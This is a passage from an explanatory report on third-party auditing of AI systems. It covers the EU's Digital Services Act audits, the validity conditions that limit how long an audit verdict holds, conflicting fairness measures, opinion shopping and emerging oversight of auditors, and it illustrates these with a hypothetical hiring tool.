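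EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG's and Deloitte's reports included similar statements. Holznagel objects that such doubts are a reason to test the algorithms. An auditor can report how a recommender system behaved in a defined sample, even though no test can cover everything it might do.

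Auditors now have a firmer benchmark for the duty to protect minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which asking users for their age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expects them to shape the audits for 2025 and 2026.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the 2026 reports published so far, most companies compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row. The case shows that an auditor can judge the substance of a platform's choices, but a negative conclusion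 does not by itself change them.

The next audits will include a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after the service receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first audit report is therefore due around December 2027.

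### What a report must contain

The DSA sets minimum contents for audit reports. According to the text of Article 37(4) in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), they include the period covered, the auditor's name, the main findings, the outside parties consulted and the opinion. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor also has to recommend measures and a timeframe. The delegated regulation adds the criteria, the materiality threshold, the audit risk analysis and the contract with the platform. For the hiring tool, a usable report would contain:

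| What a reader needs | Example | What the companies may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, version and dates | Version 4.2, without German CVs | Nothing |
| The auditor's identity, fee arrangements and interests | The employer paid; the firm sells it nothing else | Private contact details |
| Criteria and thresholds | Recruiters overrule at least 80% of planted mistakes | Planted applications that the auditor will reuse |
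| Methods and samples | 200 rejections, drawn at random | Source code and trade secrets |
| A finding on every criterion, including unresolved ones | Not met: nobody opened 29 of the 200 | Names of applicants and recruiters |
| Verdict, rule for combining findings and strength of assurance | Fail; every criterion required; reasonable assurance | Nothing |
| Recommendations and deadlines | Block rejections until a recruiter opens the application | Details of a security hole until the company closes it |
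| Conditions that end the verdict | A new model | Nothing |

The report should mark each deletion and name the finding it affects, so that readers still know the tool failed even if the auditor removed the reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The DSA also allows platforms to remove sensitive information from the public version, but Holznagel points out that this does not let auditors skip the underlying work.

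### When a verdict expires

A published verdict is already somewhat out of date. EU law gives platforms three months after an audit to publish the report. By then, a platform may have changed the algorithm the auditor examined.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to carry explicit *validity conditions*, which are the assumptions that must remain true for the finding to hold. When a key assumption fails, the finding should lapse automatically. They propose three kinds of follow-up:

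- periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance
- reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident
- continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast, such as a system's settings and outputs.

The auditor has to define precisely which events trigger an assessment. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks before launching any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Albert found that at least three first-year audits recommended clearer policies on when to assess. The auditors did not say which functions should already have triggered an assessment, because that would have required a threshold for "critical".

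For the hiring tool, the conditions could look like this:

| Change | Effect on the verdict | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The software company retrains or replaces the model | Void | Repeats the tests of accuracy and discrimination, and the planted test |
| The company moves the model to a compressed format | Void until tested, because results near a limit can flip | Repeats the tests of accuracy and discrimination |
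| The employer changes the score needed for an interview | Void | Recalculates the selection rates from existing scores and checks the recruiters' workload |
| The employer uses the tool for a new kind of job | Does not cover the new job | Tests applications for that job |
| Half the recruiters leave | The finding on catching mistakes lapses | Repeats the planted test |
| Someone discovers that the logs mark unread applications as opened | Every finding that relied on the logs lapses | Looks for other evidence |
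| The company changes the colour of a button | None, if the scores stay the same | Compares scores on a fixed set of applications |
| A year passes without any change | Expires | Repeats the audit, because applicants and recruiters change |

In the first and third rows, the whole verdict lapses, as set out in the earlier scope statement. If only one finding lapses, the auditor should mark the verdict as under review, because the verdict depends on having a valid finding for every criterion.

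### Continuous monitoring

AIUC-1 repeats its technical tests every quarter, but software can change every day. Vadlamani and colleagues propose a continuing statistical estimate, which is hard to make because the data are noisy and the correct answers may arrive late or never. An employer can count each month how many women the hiring tool selects, but it needs experienced recruiters to read the rejected applications before it can count how many qualified applicants the tool missed.

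A simple alarm can give so many false warnings that staff might learn to ignore it. Suppose the software company fixes the tool so that it selects men and women equally, at 25.5% each, and that about 83 men and 83 women apply each month. An alarm set to sound when the month's impact ratio for women falls below 0.80 would still go off by chance in about one month in five. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be more than 90%.

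If each calculation uses six months of data, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%, but a new problem could take months to show up. The auditor could use the monthly figure to prompt a quick check and the six-month figure to decide when to suspend the verdict.

Strict validity conditions can also discourage repairs. If every change to the model voids the verdict, the software company may put off fixing a known bias until the next audit. The auditor could allow an urgent repair under a published plan, mark the verdict as under review, and set a deadline of, say, 30 days for new tests. The German employer would then know that the verdict no longer covers the version it is using, and when to expect a new verdict.

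## Why no framework has become the standard

Suppose a German employer is choosing between two hiring tools. One seller offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the other a New York bias audit. The employer cannot use them to decide which tool is better, because the certificate covers how a company manages its AI and the audit covers selection rates.

Audited financial accounts are easier to compare than AI audits. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules for preparing accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing them, according to *Financial Assurance*, from the US government agency NTIA. No body has similar authority over either set of rules in AI auditing, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

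### Different readers and different uses

A manager deciding whether to release a product wants an audit to find faults early, while a regulator wants it to show whether the company broke the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that an assessment against a defined standard can trigger repairs or determine whether a product may be sold. Investigating a harm with a mix of methods is slower, but it can show that the established tests are inadequate.

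The same product can also need different audits depending on its audience. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, which sponsored one of California's new laws on auditors, gives the example of a product marketed to children instead of adults. Its evaluator needs to know about children as well as AI.

The variety of readers is a good explanation for why management audits and bias audits both exist, but not for why two bias audits of the same tool can be impossible to compare. Lenders and shareholders also have different interests, yet they read the same audited accounts.

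### Measures of fairness that cannot all hold

Experts disagree about what "fair" means, and part of their disagreement is mathematical. These are the results that Ames and Brandt argued about, with two more measures added:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 400 | 280 |
| Put forward by the tool | 300 | 210 |
| Qualified and put forward | 240 | 168 |
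| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| Recall: share of qualified applicants put forward | 60% | 60% |
| Precision: share of those put forward who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants put forward | 10% | 5.8% |

The tool treats men and women equally on recall and precision, but not on the other two measures. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. Chouldechova's version follows from a short calculation. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

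false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

For men, the formula gives 0.40/0.60 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.60 = 10%. For women, it gives 0.28/0.72 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 5.8%. If precision and recall are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the groups have different shares of qualified people, unless the tool never puts an unqualified person forward.

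Ames's measure has the same problem, because the selection rate equals *p* × recall / precision. Suppose the employer lowered the required score for women until the tool selected 300 of them, and 40 of the extra 90 were qualified. (US law bars separate cut-offs for men and women, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.) The selection rates would then be equal, so the tool would pass Ames's test. But recall for women would rise to 74% and precision would fall to 69%, so it would fail Brandt's.

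The conflict depends on the panel's judgement of who is qualified. If the panel had undervalued women's careers and 400 women were really qualified, *p* would be the same for both groups and a tool could satisfy every measure. But this tool put forward only 210 women, so its recall for women could be at most 53%, compared with 60% for men, and it would also fail Brandt's test.

The theorem rules out a definition of fairness that satisfies everyone, but a legislature or standards body can still decide which measure takes priority. New York chose the impact ratio, and a standard could require auditors to publish all four measures without claiming that they can be equal.

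Disagreement about safety is different because no theorem rules out agreement. CDT attributes part of the difficulty to uncertainty about how people will use or misuse a system. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

### Laws that leave the criteria open

A law that requires an audit could also state the criteria, but few do. The Illinois act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards". California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors signed in September 2026, directs them to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If no such standard exists, the auditor still has to choose the criteria.

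Lawmakers have a reason to be vague, since one law may cover thousands of different systems. They can also be too specific. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva write that New York's law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A legislature could avoid both problems by leaving the details to a regulator and setting a deadline, but a deadline is not always enough, as the EU's late standards show.

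### Several publishers and fast-changing systems

ISO, the European standards bodies, NIST and AIUC all publish standards or frameworks for AI. Companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU has cited EN 18286. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the Transparency Coalition's claim that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

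Having several publishers is inconvenient, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of a standard. Finance has two main sets of accounting rules, one for American companies and one that most other countries use. Investors can work with both because each is detailed and enforced by regulators. If a company followed ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and NIST's framework, a buyer of its hiring tool still would not know how many qualified applicants the tool may overlook.

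AI systems also change faster than committees write standards. By the time experts agree on a test set of 100 CVs with hidden instructions, attackers may have found better tricks and companies may have trained their tools on the test. This is a serious obstacle to standard technical tests, but it matters less for rules about outcomes. An auditor can apply the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978, to a language model because the rule concerns who gets selected, not how the software works.

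### The auditee chooses and pays

Financial incentives also discourage auditors from adopting a strict common standard. An AI company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and decides whether to rehire it. Government institutes and academics also test models, so *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) overstates the problem when it argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they selected. But an audit that needs inside access does depend on the company's consent.

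A company can exploit this by *opinion shopping*, which means looking for an auditor who will give a favourable verdict. Suppose the hiring tool fails a reasonable standard, but each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it because of leniency or error. If the software company can hire three auditors and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is:

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

With five auditors, the chance is 67%, assuming their errors are independent. If all five use the same weak test, the first auditor's result predicts most of the others.

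Strict auditors can lose business even if nobody behaves dishonestly. Suppose two audit firms each have 100 similar clients. Each year, the strict firm fails 40% of its clients and the lenient firm fails 10%. Half of the companies that fail then move to the other firm. After one year, the strict firm has 85 clients and the lenient firm has 115. If this continues, the strict firm ends up with about 40 clients and the lenient firm with 160.

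The lack of a standard weakens the market pressure that could reward strict auditors. If German employers bought only tools that a strict firm had passed, sellers would have a reason to hire that firm. But employers would have to know which firms are strict, and while auditors use different criteria, a low failure rate could mean that a firm is lenient or that it has better clients.

Money is only one source of influence on evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also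 cannot prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

The last problem is particularly hard to solve because an evaluator who accepts no fee still needs access to the next model. Bak-Coleman uses an invented case to show how these pressures can combine. The case shows that the rules have gaps, but not how often evaluators give in to the pressures.

### What auditors report and what other audits teach

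The unpublished New York audits show how a client can keep an unwelcome verdict from the public, and X's change of auditor shows how a client can avoid getting another. Neither case proves that a company bought a favourable verdict.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing. It also drew on 152 anonymous survey responses and ten interviews with leaders in the field. Its recommendations include mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and possibly accreditation for auditors. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and found that many tools help them set standards and evaluate systems, but fewer help them discover harms or hold companies to account. Both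 studies are good evidence of what practitioners lack, but neither measures how much an auditor's verdict changes when the auditee pays.

Research on financial audits comes closer. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated what audit opinions listed British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. The estimates suggested that companies succeeded in avoiding unfavourable opinions. Comparing opinions before and after a change would have missed this, because companies in trouble tend to receive bad opinions from their new auditors too.

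Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the environmental auditors who measured their pollution. To test a remedy, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The researchers introduced several changes together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from this experiment.

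The lesson about payment probably applies to AI, since a software company, like a factory owner, has a reason to want a favourable report. The method of checking is harder to apply. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor can also recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio, but there is no agreed limit for "appropriate" accuracy. Independent payment would make Ames and Brandt less dependent on the companies, but they could still disagree about fairness.

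Several proposals would change who pays or who chooses. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* favours a pooled industry fund, while the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would also accredit assessors. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. These measures would deal with different pressures:

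| Measure | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fee that does not depend on the result | A reward for a favourable verdict | The hope of next year's contract |
| A waiting period before changing jobs | The prospect of a job with the auditee | Future contracts and access |
| Public notice when a company hires or replaces an auditor | Secret failed audits | Informal talks before anyone is hired |
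| A common fund that pays and assigns auditors | The search for a lenient auditor | Industry influence over the fund |
| Repeat checks by a supervisor | Careless or generous work | Mistakes in the supervisor's own criteria |

Public notice of a change of auditor is the easiest rule to copy from finance. A listed American company that replaces its auditor has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. If a similar rule applied to the hiring tool, the German employer could at least ask why the software company had changed auditors twice in a year.

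### Who supervises the auditors

Accountants once supervised themselves. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, as the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and can penalise them. But its rules can be weakened, and Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert assess their quality controls.

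AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor, but governments and standards bodies have begun to cover parts of the job:

| Scheme | Who comes under it | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Sets requirements for their competence and audits | Published in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law | Requires registration and independence | Enacted; registration is mandatory from 2029 |
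| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek official designation | Requires the state to write criteria for designating them | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Orders a study of possible rules | Enacted; the study was due on 1 November 2026 |
| UK assurance roadmap | Firms that sell AI assurance | Sets out plans for the market | Policy paper from the previous government |
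| PCAOB-style body for AI | Auditors of frontier developers | Would approve standards and remove accreditation | Proposal |

ISO/IEC 42006 is the most specialised framework. It sets requirements for what certification bodies' auditors need to know and how they plan and carry out audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can check whether a certification body meets these requirements. This should make certificates from different bodies more consistent, but the standard does not cover auditors who test products rather than certify management systems.

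### California's register and its gaps

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor who calculates the hiring tool's impact ratios for New York alone would not have to register. The Transparency Coalition describes the law too broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

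Auditors must disclose which standards they apply and their basis for claiming that their methods are accurate. These disclosures could produce the first official record of which frameworks auditors in California use. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and state in the report any gaps in their access. But the report goes to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

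The independence rules forbid an auditor from checking their own work or having an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Reasonable payment from the auditee does not count as such an interest. An auditor also may not assign someone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role materially involved in the subject of the audit.

The rules are weaker for people moving in the other direction, from auditor to auditee. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but could apply the day after it ends. Earlier versions of the bill banned such moves for 12 months. An April 2025 California Assembly analysis described amendments meant to restrict this revolving door further, but legislators later removed the 12-month ban.

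Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's list of independence requirements. This keeps them from facing two overlapping sets of rules, and they already have a state board that can investigate them. For other auditors, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct and remove offenders from the register. The law does not require the agency to inspect audits routinely, so it may never learn of careless work unless someone complains.

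### California's voluntary designation

SB 813 creates a second status for auditors, the "independent verification organization". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to decide by January 2028 what expertise and independence an applicant must have, and when it can suspend or end a designation. Applicants have to disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. They can accept a normal market fee from the company they assess, but not one that depends on the result.

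The state will thus judge the assessors but leave most questions about the AI system to them. An earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly described it in July 2026, would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The enacted law omits this commission, which was the part of the bill most likely to make two assessors use the same criteria.

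Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system voluntary, and no company has to hire a designated assessor. Companies still have some reason to take part, because an audit could help them if they are sued. Under the law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a case about harm from an AI system, but it does not decide the case.

### Virginia, Britain and the proposed overseer

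Virginia has gone less far, with legislators approving only a study. The original bill would have created licences for organisations that verify AI systems, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill, saying it would add complexity without clear evidence of better consumer protection.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The commission has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027, but the law does not require one.

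Britain has treated auditing mainly as a young industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted at least 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It predicts that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption, but this forecast of potential sales doesn't show whether the audits work.

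Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger supervisor, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want different grades of accreditation and independent reviews of audit quality. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute called AVERI to promote such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, including Apollo Research and METR. They know the work well, but the supervisor would need to be independent of them too.

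Other proposals would create a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Lawfare traces the idea from an April proposal to a version that the White House was reviewing in July. Under Google's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A FINRA-style body would examine AI models itself, whereas a PCAOB-style body would examine the auditors, so creating one would not remove the need for the other.

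Supervision can make audits more honest before it makes them comparable. A supervisor could quickly deal with missing evidence, hidden conflicts of interest and non-random samples, but would find it harder to punish an auditor for accepting a weak safety threshold without an agreed threshold to compare it with.

### One standard now, or better standards later

The main argument for waiting to set a standard is that it could make weak methods permanent. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance told California legislators that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. CDT, which has less commercial interest in avoiding audits, also considers it very hard to design evaluations that measure what they are meant to. If everyone adopted New York's scoring rate, every audit could overlook gaps among the highest scores. Companies that had built products to pass those audits would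 then have a reason to oppose a better measure.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, CDT's article on eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. A standard for the hiring tool could fail in all three ways. It might cover the scores but not the unopened applications, ignore barriers for disabled applicants, and give the employer a certificate to show in court. If every auditor had to follow that standard, they would reach consistent verdicts but all miss the same problems.

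The argument against waiting to set a standard is that people need to compare methods in order to improve them. If each auditor of a hiring tool defines "selected" differently, nobody can tell whether a higher impact ratio reflects a fairer tool or an easier definition. New York's formula is fixed, so researchers could recognise ratios above 1 as mistakes. If auditors had been free to choose their own formula, some of these ratios would have looked like differences in method.

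A reporting standard would keep most of this benefit with less risk. For each group, auditors of hiring tools could publish the total number of applicants, how many were qualified, how many the tool put forward, and how many were both qualified and put forward. Readers could then calculate all four measures in the earlier table. Ames and Brandt could keep their own definitions of fairness, and the German employer could apply either definition to both tools.

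A measure that depends on which applicants are qualified would cost more than New York's calculation, because someone has to assess the applicants, including those the tool rejected. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample, then report who the recruiters were and how often they agreed. The standard could also set a date for its own review, so that auditors would not have to keep using a poor measure until a scandal forced a change.

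On balance, common definitions and reporting rules are worth adopting now, but common pass marks should wait until there is evidence for a particular use. Where errors are so harmful that a provisional limit is better than none, a public authority should set one before that evidence exists and publish its reasons.

### What is converging

Agreement is growing fastest on management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ in purpose, but both require a company to assign responsibilities, manage risks and keep records. ISO/IEC 42006 adds common rules for the bodies that issue certificates. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the American accountants' association, AICPA, have announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1 certification. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so the announcement shows that suppliers are working together but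 not that buyers have accepted the result.

Views on auditors' competence and independence are also converging. California's two laws and the Illinois act all require relevant expertise and limit conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the same subject for evaluators of the most capable models, which resulted in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Views differ more on how long people should wait before moving between auditor and auditee, and on whether the auditee should pay for the audit.

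Training enough auditors could take longer than writing the rules. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* cites research on audits in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals and aviation, that supports training, standardisation and accreditation for AI auditors. It also says that demand for experts in responsible AI substantially exceeds supply. This shortage could limit the benefit of requiring auditors to have such expertise.

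There is much less agreement on technical tests and thresholds. Bias tests said to measure the same thing can rank models in unrelated orders, and there is no common minimum for how many qualified applicants a hiring tool must find.
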